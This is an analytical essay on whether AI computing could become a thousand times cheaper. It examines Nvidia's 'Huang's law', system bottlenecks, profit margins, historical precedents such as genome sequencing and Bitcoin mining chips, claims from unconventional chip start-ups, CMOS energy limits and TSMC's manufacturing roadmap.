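Many people call the pace of Nvidia's progress "Huang's law", after the company's chief executive. IEEE Spectrum coined the name and a Wall Street Journal column popularised it, according to Merritt's Nvidia blog post *Heeding Huang's Law*. The law has no fixed formula, but Nvidia usually illustrates it with a thousandfold gain in about a decade.

Huang attributes the gains to Nvidia designing the chip, the system around it, the software libraries and the algorithms together. He said in an interview, summarised in Slashdot's *Nvidia's Huang Says His AI Chips Are Improving Faster Than Moore's Law*, that this lets the company "innovate across the entire stack". His explanation has some merit, because shorter numbers and block instructions helped much more together than apart, and neither would have helped without software to use them.

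The software gains are large, but they don't accumulate from one chip to the next, as sustained growth would require. In the *NUS120* lecture, Dally said that the H100's results on MLPerf, a standard set of tests, improved 2.5 to 3 times in six months on the same hardware. Nvidia had submitted the first results after only about a week of tuning. If each new chip starts badly tuned and then improves threefold, that improvement won't appear in a comparison between two well-tuned chips.

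Huang also made a larger claim on an earnings call, saying that Nvidia had made the processing of large language models a million times faster in ten years, counting new chips, systems, links, software and algorithms. PC Gamer's *Nvidia predicts AI models one million times more powerful than ChatGPT* noted that it wasn't clear how to measure this. A similar figure from Dally is easier to break down. The computing needed to train a leading model grew about 10-million-fold between 2012 and 2024, with a factor of 5,000 coming from faster GPUs and a factor of 2,000 from using more of them, which developers had to pay for.

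Del Sozzo and colleagues object to the way Nvidia measures single chips. In the version Huang presented in 2024, speed rises from 19 trillion operations per second on the P100 of 2016 to 20,000 trillion on the B200 of 2024. That is 1,053x in eight years, or 138% a year. But the first figure is at FP16 and the second is at FP4 with sparsity. Taking out 4x for the shorter format and 2x for sparsity leaves

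1,053/(4 × 2) ≈ 132x

or 84% a year. The starting point helps as well, because the P100 was the last major chip before Tensor Cores. Del Sozzo and colleagues' own FP16 trend of 62% a year rises to 73% if sparsity counts, which is still only a little over half of Huang's rate.

Their criticism is more convincing about future gains than past ones. Customers who moved from FP16 to FP4 did get faster answers from their chips, but nobody can make that move twice. The choice of rate also matters a lot, because over five years 138% a year compounds to 76x, 73% to 15x and 62% to 11x. Even at Nvidia's own rate, five years of Huang's law would fall short of a thousandfold gain by a factor of 13, before accounting for price.

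### When compute, memory and networking improve together

We can multiply Dally's four factors together because they all act on the speed of arithmetic, but we can't multiply a gain in arithmetic by a gain in memory, as an earlier example showed. Networking is a third part of the system that can delay the other two.

Suppose a group of chips is running a language model. To produce the next token, the chips spend 2 milliseconds on arithmetic, 8 milliseconds reading weights from memory and 4 milliseconds exchanging results. If all three happen at the same time, the step takes 8 milliseconds. A new generation of chips then speeds up each part by a different amount.

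| Part | Old time | Improvement | New time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Arithmetic | 2 ms | 10x | 0.2 ms |
| Memory | 8 ms | 2.5x | 3.2 ms |
| Networking | 4 ms | 2x | 2 ms |
| Whole step | 8 ms | 2.5x | 3.2 ms |

The customer gets a 2.5x gain, though an advertisement could multiply the three improvements and announce 50x. The gain would still be 2.5x if arithmetic had improved a hundredfold. If the three parts ran one after another, the step would go from 14 milliseconds to 5.4, a gain of 2.6x.

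The same hardware can do much better when a model reads a long prompt. The chips can then use each weight for many tokens at once, so arithmetic takes most of the time. If arithmetic takes 40 milliseconds and the other two parts are as before, the step shrinks from 40 milliseconds to 4, a gain of 10x. But when the model writes its answer for a single user, memory is the bottleneck again. Dally said in Singapore that the memory is then busy all the time while the arithmetic units are idle.

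This mismatch has been growing. In data collected by Del Sozzo and colleagues, FP16 speed rose 32.5% a year relative to memory bandwidth, or about 17-fold in a decade. To keep a new chip as busy as one from ten years earlier, a program has to do about 17 times as much arithmetic with each byte it reads.

### Profit margins

How much a lower profit margin adds to compute per dollar depends on how high the margin was to begin with. Let m be the share of the price left over after the cost of production. If that share falls from m₀ to m₁ and production costs stay the same, compute per dollar rises by a factor of

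(1 − m₁)/(1 − m₀)

| Old margin | New margin | Gain in compute per dollar |
|---|---|---|
| 75% | 50% | 2x |
| 75% | 25% | 3x |
| 75% | 0% | 4x |
| 90% | 50% | 5x |

Epoch AI, which prices Google's TPU v6e near cost, estimates that it delivers 2.5 times as much compute per dollar as Nvidia's GB300. The gap gives only a rough idea of how much compute per dollar could rise if Nvidia cut its margin, because part of it comes from differences between the chips.

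A margin of zero is unrealistic because sales also have to pay for the design. Dally estimated that designing a new GPU takes 3,000 person-years. At an assumed $300,000 per person-year, that comes to $900 million, less than 3% of the $32 billion that customers spent on GB300s in the last quarter of 2025. Software and failed projects add to the cost, but competition could probably force prices down a long way before Nvidia stopped earning back its costs.

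Such a fall could happen only once. After a drop in margin from 75% to 25%, giving up all the remaining profit would raise compute per dollar by only another third. Suppose the drop takes five years, while compute per dollar would otherwise grow at the recent 49% a year. The total gain is 7.3 × 3, or about 22x, equivalent to 86% a year. Anyone who extended that rate for five more years would forecast another 22x, although improvements in the technology would provide only 7.3x.

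If a 75% margin fell to zero and every part of the generous 14x estimate came true, compute per dollar would rise about 56-fold in five years.

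## Past thousandfold gains and claims for new kinds of chip

A gain of 1,000x instead of 56x would be unusual, but gains that large have happened. The cost of sequencing a human genome fell a thousandfold in five years. Bitcoin mining improved even more in about the same time, and the cost of getting a given answer from an AI system is now falling faster than either. None of these made general-purpose computing a thousand times cheaper, and the reasons can help readers judge companies that promise such gains from unconventional chips.

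### Sequencing a human genome

Sequencing DNA means reading the order of its chemical letters, called bases. A human genome has about three billion bases. Since 2001, the US National Human Genome Research Institute (NHGRI) has tracked the cost of sequencing at the laboratories it funds. *The NHGRI Genome Sequencing Cost Curve*, by Wetterstrand and LoTempio, gives the full series.

| October | Cost per genome | Fall since the previous October |
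|---|---|---|
| 2007 | $7,147,571 | 1.5x |
| 2008 | $342,502 | 21x |
| 2009 | $70,333 | 4.9x |
| 2010 | $29,092 | 2.4x |
| 2011 | $7,743 | 3.8x |
| 2012 | $6,618 | 1.2x |

From 2007 to 2012 the cost fell by a factor of 1,080. Every five-year period that starts between July 2006 and October 2007 shows a fall of more than a thousandfold, so the result doesn't depend on a lucky choice of dates. The largest fall, by a factor of 1,533, is in the period that starts in April 2007.

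The cause was a new method. Until late 2007 the laboratories used Sanger sequencing, which reads 500 to 600 bases at a time from a fairly small number of DNA fragments. In January 2008 they switched to machines that read much shorter pieces, but from millions of fragments at once. The cost fell 31-fold within 15 months of the last cost figure for Sanger sequencing.

Short reads are harder to fit together, so a laboratory has to read the genome more times. NHGRI assumes 6 times for Sanger sequencing and 30 times for the shortest reads. The cost of a raw base therefore fell about five times as much as the cost of a genome, roughly 5,400x compared with 1,080x. A manufacturer could truthfully have advertised the 5,400x, but its customers would not have gained that much.

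Even the 1,080x figure slightly overstates the gain. The figures since 2008 are for human DNA that a laboratory can compare with an existing reference genome, which is easier than assembling a genome from nothing. They also leave out quality control and most of the analysis. If a project spent $5,000 analysing each genome in both years, its total cost per genome fell about 620x.

The thousandfold fall also happened only once. In the five years to October 2006 the cost fell 9-fold, and in the five years after October 2012 it fell 6.5-fold, close to the 5.7-fold improvement that a two-year doubling time gives. Someone who extended the 2007–12 rate would have forecast a $6 genome for late 2017, when the actual cost was $1,015.

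People who followed the field had some warning of the drop. NHGRI began funding new sequencing methods in 2004, and the first new machines went on sale in 2005, more than two years before the cost collapsed. Forecasts made while the cost was falling were also reasonable. NHGRI's *The Road to the $1000 Genome* (2010) mentions predictions that a genome would cost $1,000 or less within three to five years. The cost was down to $1,363 by July 2015, though it didn't go below $1,000 until November 2019.

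### Bitcoin mining

Bitcoin mining is a closer comparison, because it is a computation and the gains came from chips. A miner's computer takes a block of data, adds an arbitrary number, and runs the result through SHA-256, a fixed formula that scrambles its input. If the output is below a certain threshold, the miner earns new bitcoins; otherwise, the computer changes the number and tries again. Each attempt, called a hash, is independent of the others, so a chip can make as many at once as it has room for.

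Miners started with ordinary processors and moved to graphics processors in 2010. Some then used FPGAs, chips whose wiring the owner can reconfigure. From early 2013 they bought ASICs, chips built to do one job. The table shows a typical machine from each main stage, with rounded prices. Miners reported the first two speeds, and the other two come from the makers' specifications.

| Machine | In use for mining | Million hashes per second | Price | Million hashes per second per dollar | Million hashes per joule |
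|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Intel Core i7 processor | 2010 | 20 | $300 | 0.07 | 0.15 |
| AMD Radeon HD 5870 graphics card | 2010 | 400 | $400 | 1 | 2.1 |
| Avalon, an early ASIC miner | early 2013 | 66,000 | $1,300 | 51 | 106 |
| Bitmain Antminer S5 | end of 2014 | 1,155,000 | $400 | 2,900 | 2,000 |

Hashes per dollar rose about 2,900-fold from the graphics card to the Antminer, in under five years. The gain from the ordinary processor to the Antminer was more than 40,000-fold. Ordinary FLOP/s per dollar rose less than fourfold over the same period, at the 33% a year that Epoch AI found for graphics processors.

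An Antminer can only mine cryptocurrency, so it contributed nothing to general-purpose compute per dollar.

The mining chips improved so quickly for two reasons. The first was specialisation, and almost all of the gain from it came in one step. The Avalon's chips used a 110-nanometre manufacturing process, several generations behind the graphics card's 40-nanometre process, but the Avalon still did 50 times as many hashes per dollar as the card. A circuit built for one formula doesn't have to decode instructions and needs hardly any memory.

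The second was catching up in manufacturing. In *The Accelerator Wall*, Fuchs and Wentzlaff (2019) compared mining ASICs introduced between late 2012 and 2016. Hashes per second for each square millimetre of chip rose 510-fold. Better transistors account for a factor of 307 and better design for a factor of only 1.7. The first of these chips used a 130-nanometre process that was about a decade old, and the last used a 16-nanometre process that was nearly new. In under four years, mining companies went through manufacturing improvements that had taken the rest of the industry about 14 years.

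Miners couldn't do that again. CoinDesk reported in 2014 that they were "hitting the wall" because most already used the newest manufacturing processes available and had to wait for the next one. AI accelerators have been on or near the newest process for years, so they can't make similar gains by catching up.

### Why returns to specialisation run out

Fuchs and Wentzlaff wanted to know how much designers achieve when the transistors stay the same. They collected data sheets for 1,612 processors and 1,001 graphics processors and built a model of what a chip should be capable of, given its area, manufacturing process, clock speed and power. They then divided the improvement in performance by the improvement the model predicts:

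chip specialisation return = gain in performance ÷ gain from better or more transistors

For the mining chips this is 510/307, or about 1.7. It didn't rise at all in the last two years of the data.

Other mature kinds of chip look much the same. Between 2006 and 2017 the speed of chips for decoding video rose by up to 64x, but the fastest had around 36 times as many transistors as the first, and those transistors were also faster. The return from design was below 1, so the newest chips made slightly worse use of their transistors than the first. In tests with video games, graphics processors produced four to six times as many frames per second in 2017 as in 2011. Changes in design accounted for a factor of between 0.95 and 1.44 in that increase.

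The argument for a limit is that, for one fixed calculation and a fixed number of transistors, only so many arrangements are worth trying. Designers find the best ideas early and can use each one only once. In a post on Computer Architecture Today, Fuchs and Wentzlaff add that the applications most suitable for a special chip also hit the limit soonest. These applications are simple, highly parallel and popular enough to cover the cost of the design work, so engineers soon arrive at something near the best possible chip.

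AI is a partial exception because the calculation keeps changing. The same post found that returns from specialisation were still improving for deep learning, because researchers kept inventing methods that suited the hardware better. Nvidia's block instructions brought such a return, but they have left little overhead to remove.

The study's model ends with the 5-nanometre process, and manufacturers have since moved beyond it, so transistors kept improving for longer than the study allowed for. This delays the limit but doesn't weaken the argument about design, which matters more for judging a start-up that promises 1,000x from a new architecture. The start-up may well get one large gain over a general-purpose chip, but after that it will need better transistors as much as its competitors do.

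### The cost of a fixed AI capability

The third case is much faster than the other two and still under way. Roodman and Bye (2026), in *AI is getting cheaper faster than any other transformative technology*, summarise an Epoch AI study of what it costs to reach a given score on five tests of mathematics, science and games. The cost fell about 47% a quarter, or 13-fold a year. At that rate a thousandfold fall takes

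ln 1,000 / ln 13 ≈ 2.7 years

In Roodman and Bye's main example, an OpenAI reasoning model could score 75% on GPQA Diamond in January 2025 for about 30 cents a question. Less than 18 months later, GPT-5.6 Luna did as well for $0.0004 a question, which they calculate as a 725-fold fall. At the average rate, the price would have fallen about 47-fold in 18 months. The example is extreme partly because the cost of a capability falls fastest when the capability is new, at about 75-fold a year, and slows to 4.7-fold a year after two years. Roodman and Bye suggest this is because a company can charge a premium for something nobody else offers, until competitors catch up.

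Chips explain only a small part of this. If compute per dollar grows 1.49-fold a year, everything else has to supply

13 / 1.49 ≈ 8.7x a year

On a logarithmic scale, chips account for about 16% of the fall. Their share would be larger if they delivered more than their peak speeds suggest. Epoch AI's model of long-running agents implies that performance per dollar rose about 2.5x a year between the H100 and the GB300, which would raise the share to about 35%. But the GB300's advantage came largely from handling very long contexts, and the questions in GPQA Diamond are short, so 16% is probably more accurate.

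Software accounts for only part of the 84%. *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)* (2026) quotes an estimate by Gundlach and colleagues that algorithms improved by about 3x a year. They used only open models, to limit the effect of changing profit margins, and divided out the effect of cheaper hardware. If the 3x figure also applies to Epoch AI's tests, the fall breaks down as follows.

| Source | Factor per year | Share on a logarithmic scale |
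|---|---|---|
| Chips | 1.5x | 16% |
| Algorithms | 3x | 43% |
| Everything else | 2.9x | 42% |
| Total | 13x | 100% |

So software accounts for at least two fifths of the fall, and possibly as much as four fifths. The share is uncertain because the last row includes more efficient programs for serving models, lower profit margins, and models that do better on tests than in ordinary use.

Better serving software can greatly lower the price of using a model. In July 2026 OpenAI cut the price of GPT-5.6 Luna by 80%, which gave customers five times as much use of the same model per dollar. Willison (2026) reports in *Advancing the price-performance frontier with GPT‑5.6* that the company credited another of its models with finding ways to spread the load better and keep the chips from sitting idle. OpenAI may also have accepted a smaller margin. A reader of Roodman and Bye's article suggested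 that part of the fall in prices across the industry may be a subsidy from investors, since AI companies have been losing money.

The tests may exaggerate how fast costs are falling. Tom's Hardware's *The price of AI is crashing* notes that costs fell faster on tests without randomised elements, which are easier for developers to train for. Epoch AI's *How persistent is the inference cost burden* warns that small models trained to imitate large ones do unusually well on benchmarks but fail more easily elsewhere. Another reader of the article expected the cost of finished, checked work to fall much more slowly, because it includes retries and the time of the person who approves the result.

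I would still be surprised if these corrections removed most of the trend, but it is a trend in the price of results. A company could truthfully say that "AI will be 1,000 times cheaper in three years" even if its chips improved only 3.3-fold.

### Chips that work differently

The three gains had different causes. Sequencing changed its method, Bitcoin mining narrowed the task to one formula and caught up with existing manufacturing technology, and AI became cheaper mostly through improvements outside the chip. As in the first two cases, companies with unconventional chips usually propose a new physical method, a narrower task, or both, and they tend to advertise energy savings.

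Electricity is a small part of the cost of owning and running an accelerator. A 10,000-fold cut in energy use therefore makes computing much cheaper only if the chip also costs less per unit of computation, or if a power shortage keeps the owner from running more chips.

**Extropic** has made the largest claim. Its chips contain probabilistic bits, circuits that flip at random between 0 and 1 and can be biased towards either. An ordinary chip calculates random numbers with many exact operations, whereas these circuits get them from electrical noise. In *An efficient probabilistic hardware architecture for diffusion-like models* (2025), Jelinčič and colleagues at the company estimated that such hardware could match a graphics processor on a simple image task using about one ten-thousandth of the energy.

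The task was to generate tiny black-and-white pictures of clothes. The researchers built and measured the random-bit circuit, but the 10,000x comes from a model of a full-sized chip that did not yet exist. It compares energy use, and the paper's headline claim doesn't cover price. For colour pictures, the researchers combined the probabilistic part with a conventional neural network, which limits the saving. If the conventional part takes a tenth of the energy the whole job used to take, the total can't fall more than tenfold.

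In October 2025, Extropic said that a few partners were testing XTR-0, a development board built around small prototype chips, and that a much larger chip, Z1, would follow in 2026. A measurement of Z1 on a task that customers already pay for would be far better evidence than the original estimate.

Taalas takes specialisation further than anyone else by building the weights of one language model into the chip's wiring, so the chip doesn't have to fetch them from memory. In February 2026 the company introduced its first product, the HC1, which runs Llama 3.1 8B, a small open model from 2024. Taalas reported about 17,000 tokens a second for a single user, nearly ten times as fast as the quickest competing system. It also said that the chip used a tenth of the power and cost a twentieth as much to build.

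This was a working chip, and Taalas put a chatbot online so anyone could see its speed. But the comparison favours Taalas because it measures speed for a single user, where ordinary accelerators are weakest. An accelerator that gave 100 users 170 tokens a second each would also produce 17,000 tokens a second in total. The cost to build also differs from the price a customer pays. Taalas acknowledged that it had compressed the weights into 3-bit and 6-bit formats, which made the answers somewhat worse.

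The more serious problem is that the model can't be replaced. Taalas says it can put a new model into silicon in about two months by changing only two layers of the chip, but a customer who wants that model has to buy new hardware. Meanwhile the owner of an ordinary accelerator gets better models for nothing. If algorithms alone make a given capability 3 times cheaper each year, they cancel a 20-fold advantage in

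ln 20 / ln 3 ≈ 2.7 years

At 8.7x a year, the rate for everything except chips, it takes about 17 months. A chip cheap enough to throw away after a year could still be a good buy for someone with a stable, high-volume task. It would lower the cost of that task without making computing in general much cheaper.

**Unconventional AI**, founded by Naveen Rao, who previously ran AI at the software company Databricks, wants to run neural networks directly on the physical behaviour of analogue circuits. When it announced $475 million in funding in December 2025, its stated aim was a computer as energy-efficient as a brain, which runs on about 20 watts. This is a target in the sense used earlier. Some investors clearly think the idea is worth the risk, but a forecaster needs a task, a baseline and a measurement to assess an improvement ratio.

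**Lightmatter** has published much more complete measurements for a different idea, doing arithmetic with light. In *Universal photonic artificial intelligence acceleration* (2025), a paper in Nature, Ahmed and colleagues at the company described a processor that ran an image classifier, a language model and a program that plays Atari games, with accuracy close to that of ordinary electronics. It did 65.5 trillion 16-bit operations a second, using 78 watts of electrical power and 1.6 watts of light:

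65.5 / 79.6 ≈ 0.8 trillion operations per second per watt

An H100 peaks at about 1,000 trillion operations per second at 16 bits and draws up to 700 watts, which works out to 1.4 trillion operations per second per watt. The optical processor, though among the best yet demonstrated, was therefore less efficient than an electronic chip that had been on sale since 2022. Multiplying with light takes very little energy, but the data begin and end as electronic bits, and converting them takes power. The comparison is a bit unfair to a first-generation device, since Nvidia's chip builds on decades of refinement and uses a newer manufacturing process. Lightmatter's commercial products are optical links that carry data between chips and help conventional accelerators work together.

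### From a laboratory ratio to cheaper computing

A new kind of chip could still cut the cost of computing as sharply as new machines cut the cost of DNA sequencing. A forecaster can look for such a chip by asking a few questions about each advertised ratio, though most ratios don't hold up when checked this way.

1. **Did anyone measure a complete system?** The measurement should include memory, conversion between analogue and digital signals, and whatever ordinary computer the chip needs beside it. Extropic's 10,000x fails here because it comes from a model, while Taalas and Lightmatter measured working hardware.

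2. **Was the baseline any good?** Besides being the best available, the conventional accelerator should be working under a normal load and giving answers of the same quality. A small model on a large graphics processor is a poor baseline because it leaves most of the processor idle.

3. **Can the chip run models that appeared after its design was finished?** Ordinary accelerators do this all the time. A chip that can't has made one product cheaper, as mining ASICs did.

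4. **What does a customer pay for the work?** A price list and a delivery date are better evidence than a ratio of energy or manufacturing cost. Early prices can mislead in both directions, since a start-up may sell at a loss or in volumes too small to be economical.

5. **Have outsiders repeated the result?** MLPerf is one place to look, and a customer who publishes its own bills would be even better.

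6. **How much of the whole job does the chip speed up?** If it handles a share s of the original cost and makes that share g times cheaper, the overall gain is

1 / ((1 − s) + s/g)

If new hardware takes over work that makes up 95% of a job's cost and does it 10,000 times more cheaply, the whole job becomes only about 20 times cheaper. To make the whole job 1,000 times cheaper, the hardware would have to take over more than 99.9% of the original cost, which includes memory, networking and every step that still runs on an ordinary chip.

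## How much room is left and how fast it could be used

The best estimates suggest that physics leaves room for the cost of computing on the present kind of chip to fall roughly a thousandfold, and not much more. Achieving that within five years, by 2031, looks much harder.

### What an operation costs in energy

Chips turn nearly all the electricity they use into heat, and a cooling system can remove only so much. At the efficiency of an H100, a chip a thousand times as fast would draw 700 kilowatts, so chipmakers would also have to cut the energy used per operation to reach that speed.

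Jalapeño, OpenAI's first chip, is among the most efficient so far. Shan, Xie and Nanos (2026), in *OpenAI Jalapeño*, report that its latest version does 13.4 × 10¹⁵ operations a second at FP4, with a power rating of 700 watts:

700 / (13.4 × 10¹⁵) ≈ 5.2 × 10⁻¹⁴ joules per operation

By the same calculation, Nvidia's Rubin needs between 5.1 and 6.6 × 10⁻¹⁴ joules, depending on its power setting.

The theoretical minimum is far lower. In 1961 the physicist Rolf Landauer argued that erasing a bit must release heat. Erasing means setting a device to 0 whether it held a 0 or a 1 before. That merges two possible states into one, and thermodynamics requires at least this much heat in exchange:

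E = kT ln 2

Here k is Boltzmann's constant, 1.38 × 10⁻²³ joules per kelvin, and T is the temperature. At 300 kelvin, about room temperature, the Landauer limit is 2.9 × 10⁻²¹ joules. One operation on Jalapeño uses 18 million times as much energy.

Part of the gap is the extra energy needed for reliability. Heat jostles the electrons that store a bit, and the chance that they jump an energy barrier E is roughly e^(−E/kT) per attempt. For a barrier of kT ln 2 that chance is one half, so the device could not store the bit. At 60 kT it is about 10⁻²⁶. Ho, Erdil and Besiroglu (2023), in *Limits to the Energy Efficiency of CMOS Microprocessors*, allow 10 to 100 times the Landauer energy for this reason.

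An operation also requires many transistors to switch. A circuit that multiplies two 4-bit numbers has about 300 transistors, and perhaps a tenth of them switch each time. The control circuits around it can add many more.

Wires probably use more energy than the transistors do. A wire holds electric charge, and the chip has to supply that charge again whenever the signal changes. The energy is the wire's capacitance (how much charge it holds per volt) times the square of the voltage. With the figures that Ho and colleagues give for current chips, 2 picofarads per centimetre, 240 nanometres of wire per transistor and 0.7 volts, one short wire takes

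(2 × 10⁻¹⁰ × 2.4 × 10⁻⁷) × 0.7² ≈ 2.4 × 10⁻¹⁷ joules

or about 8,000 times the Landauer limit. Capacitance per centimetre has not improved since at least 2007. Thinner wires hold a little less charge, but their resistance rises faster, which slows the signal. A lower voltage would help more, but leakage, the problem that ended Dennard scaling, makes voltages much below 0.2 to 0.5 volts impractical.

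### The limit for today's kind of chip

Nearly all digital chips use a technology called CMOS. To estimate how efficient it could become, Ho and colleagues add the energy for transistors to the energy for wires:

energy per operation = (energy per switch × switches) + (capacitance per metre × wire length × wires × voltage²)

They then choose a range for the best value each quantity could reach.

| Quantity | Best achievable | Today |
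|---|---|---|
| Energy per transistor switch | 3 × 10⁻²⁰ to 10⁻¹⁸ joules | 10⁻¹⁶ to 10⁻¹³ joules |
| Switches, and wires charged, per 4-bit operation | 30 to 3,000 | – |
| Capacitance of wires | 0.2 to 2 pF/cm | 2 pF/cm |
| Average wire length | 12.5 to 190 nm | about 240 nm |
| Voltage | 0.1 to 0.6 V | about 0.7 V |

Drawing values at random from these ranges many times gave a geometric mean of 4.7 × 10¹⁵ FP4 operations per joule. The standard deviation was 0.7 orders of magnitude, or a factor of five in either direction.

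Ho and colleagues compared this with the H100, which does 1.4 × 10¹² FP16 operations per joule. They assumed that a 16-bit operation takes 16 times the energy of a 4-bit one, and concluded that efficiency gains have about even odds of stopping before they reach 207-fold. Their summary gives a range of 50x to 1,000x.

Newer chips have not used up this room. Jalapeño does 1.9 × 10¹³ FP4 operations per joule, about 1/250 of the estimated limit. This gap looks larger than the H100's because real chips have gained less from short formats than the assumed factor of 16. A thousandfold gain over Jalapeño would require the true limit to be at least about four times the central estimate. The chance of that is about one in five if the uncertainty follows a bell curve on a logarithmic scale.

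The estimate is generous in one respect, because it counts mainly the short wires inside an arithmetic unit. Reading a bit from a separate memory chip takes about 5 × 10⁻¹² joules, so fetching one 4-bit weight uses as much energy as nearly 400 operations on Jalapeño. A program that uses each weight only a few times would reach a memory limit long before this one.

The estimate also assumes that engineers keep to the current approach, so it leaves out analogue and optical computing, chips that calculate inside their memory, and reversible circuits. Reversible circuits would recover most of the energy stored in a wire instead of turning it into heat, and Landauer's argument sets no minimum energy for a computation that erases nothing. But these circuits require a thorough redesign, and no company sells an AI accelerator that uses them.

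Electricity costs much less than the chip, but it still limits how far total costs can fall. Ho and colleagues estimate that an H100 uses about $3,000 of electricity over five years, so even a free chip would cut the total only 11-fold, from $33,000 to $3,000. To do the same work for $33, a thousandth of the present cost, energy efficiency would have to improve at least 91-fold. If it improved 207-fold, electricity would take about $14 of the $33, and the chip would have to become 1,600 times cheaper for the work it does, which physics doesn't rule out.

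### Ceilings on speed and on compute per dollar

Epoch AI's *Predicting GPU Performance* estimates the limit from the size of transistors. The researchers fitted a model to 1,948 graphics processors from 2006 to 2021 and found that the size in the name of the manufacturing process and the number of cores explained almost all the progress in peak FP32 speed. They extended both trends until each reached a limit. The limit for size was mostly between 0.7 and 3 nanometres, and 0.7 nanometres is roughly the scale of a silicon atom. The limit for cores was set by the smallest number of transistors that can make up a useful core, about one to two million.

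In the median run, transistors stop shrinking in 2030 and the number of cores stops growing in 2033. Speed levels off at between 10¹⁴ and 10¹⁵ FLOP/s. That is only 5 to 50 times the speed of AMD's RX 7600, a mid-range card from 2023 that reaches 2 × 10¹³ FLOP/s.

That ceiling is too low for AI chips. The model excludes chip stacking and Tensor Cores, which had given AI chips a large jump in speed by 2021. Process names have also become a poor guide to size. Transistors in a "3-nanometre" process are about 48 nanometres apart, according to Ho and colleagues, so the name can approach atomic dimensions long before the transistor does. The forecast that shrinking will slow around 2030 is more convincing. In an industry roadmap that Ho and colleagues cite, the spacing falls only to 38 nanometres by 2037, which would fit about 1.6 times as many transistors into the same area.

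Epoch AI also converts its ceiling into 10²² to 10²³ FLOP per dollar, assuming three years of use, but the conversion seems to leave out the chip's price. A chip that does 10¹⁴ to 10¹⁵ operations a second does 10²² to 10²³ in three years. If it costs $1,000, each dollar buys a thousandth of that.

*GATE* has the most optimistic ceiling. It starts with hardware that does 10¹⁸ FLOP per year for each dollar of its price, about the level of an H100, and allows this to rise to 10²³, a factor of 100,000. The ceiling comes from the efficiency limit of Ho and colleagues and an electricity price of 1 cent per kilowatt-hour:

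5 × 10¹⁵ FLOP per joule × 3.6 × 10⁸ joules per dollar ≈ 10²⁴ FLOP per dollar

Spreading this over ten years of use gives 10²³ a year.

Much of the factor of 100,000 comes from changing the terms of the comparison. The starting point is at 16 bits and the ceiling at 4 bits, which accounts for a factor of 16. Electricity also becomes ten times cheaper than it is now. With 16-bit numbers throughout and electricity at 10 cents, the ceiling is

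(2.9 × 10¹⁴ × 3.6 × 10⁷) / 10 ≈ 10²¹ FLOP per year per dollar

which is 1,000 times the starting level and matches the bottom of *GATE*'s own range, 10²¹ to 10²⁵. Using 4 bits throughout gives the same answer, since AMD's Helios rack already provides about 1.7 × 10¹⁹ FP4 operations a year per dollar and the ceiling at 10 cents is about 1.7 × 10²². Hardware that lasted five years instead of ten would double the room. But every version of the ceiling treats electricity as the only cost, so the chip itself would have to be almost free.

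*GATE* also assumes that progress slows as it nears the ceiling, in proportion to the distance left on a logarithmic scale. If the ceiling were 1,000 times the present level, growth would fall to half its current rate after a 32-fold gain. A higher ceiling delays the slowdown, so its height affects the forecast long before progress reaches it.

### The calendar of a new chip

Most of the chips that customers can buy in 2028 are already being designed. Even OpenAI's Jalapeño, which had an unusually fast start, took more than a year to reach tape-out, when the finished design goes to the factory. According to Shan and colleagues, OpenAI began hiring and designing in the middle of 2024 and reached tape-out about 16 months later, in November 2025. OpenAI (2026) gives a figure of nine months and calls the project probably the fastest of its kind ever, but it starts counting later, from the "initial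 design".

The engineers received working chips about six months after tape-out. They tested the chips, wrote software and sent the factory a revised design with about 25% better performance per watt. OpenAI's *Jalapeño’s first results show industry-leading speed and efficiency in AI inference* (2026) sets the first deployment for the end of 2026. Shan and colleagues expect most of the scheduled production to come at the end of 2027, nearly three and a half years after the project began. Nvidia, which has far more experience with large launches, taped out Rubin in October 2025 and was starting to ship systems ten months later.

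Even if each chip takes years to develop, a company can release a new one every year by working on several generations at once. OpenAI is already well into its second generation. But a discovery made today can't improve the chips on sale next year, and five years gives designers time for only one or two rounds of learning from a finished chip before starting the next.

### What new manufacturing will add

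TSMC, the Taiwanese company that makes most of the leading AI chips, publishes the gains it expects from each manufacturing process, including gains in speed and power use. These two gains are normally alternatives, because a designer can use the better transistors to make a chip run faster or to make it use less electricity.

| Process | Compared with | Speed at the same power | Power at the same speed | Density of logic |
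|---|---|---|---|---|
| N7 | N16 | up to +30% | −55% | 3x |
| N3E | N5 | about +20% | over −30% | 1.6x |
| N2P | N3E | +18% | −36% | 1.2x |
| A16 | N2P | +8–10% | −15–20% | up to 1.1x (whole chip) |
| A14 | N2 | up to +15% | up to −30% | over 1.2x |
| A13 | A14 | not given | not given | about 1.06x |

The N3E row comes from TSMC's page on mobile chips, and the last row comes from TSMC (2026), which announces a 6% saving in area. Density used to provide most of the benefit of a new process, but its contribution has fallen sharply, while power savings have held up better.

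Jalapeño and Rubin both use a version of the 3-nanometre process. Moving from there to A14, which TSMC (2025) plans to put into production in 2028, would cut energy per operation to roughly

0.64 × 0.70 ≈ 0.45

of its present level, a gain of about 2.2x, and fit about 1.4 times as much logic into the same area. A13 follows in 2029 and adds little. The processes available to a chip designer for most of the next five years are therefore already known, and together they offer something like a doubling. They will also cost more per wafer, which reduces the gain per dollar.

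These dates are more likely to be delayed than brought forward. TSMC's website still gives 2026 for A16, while Tom's Hardware's *TSMC unveils process technology roadmap through 2029* reports 2027. In October, Focus Taiwan's *TSMC evaluating Texas production, cooperation with Terafab* (2026) reported slightly lower figures for A14, with density up by "almost 20 percent".

TSMC's leaders have been more optimistic about whole systems. In *How We'll Reach a 1 Trillion Transistor GPU* (2024), Liu, then TSMC's chairman, and Wong, its chief scientist, wrote that "energy-efficient performance" had tripled every two years for 15 years and would continue to do so. That comes to about 16x in five years. But the measure multiplies energy efficiency by speed, so a 4x improvement in each would produce the 16x. Liu and Wong also wrote that the technology will get harder to develop.

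They expect much of the progress to come from packaging, which joins several pieces of silicon into one product. TSMC's largest packages now hold 5.5 times the area that a lithography machine can print at once. The company plans to raise this to 14 times in 2028, enough for about ten large computing dies and 20 stacks of memory. Shorter links between the dies save energy and time. But as with Blackwell's second die, most of the extra speed comes from the additional silicon, which the customer pays for.

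### Factories and memory

Even a much better chip may not make computing cheaper if a shortage lets the seller raise its margin. In June 2026, TSMC's chief executive, C. C. Wei, told shareholders that the company would not be able to meet demand for a long time and that he would like to raise prices (Thubron, *TSMC CEO says it will be "a long time"*). The article also describes shortages of equipment, packaging, power and memory.

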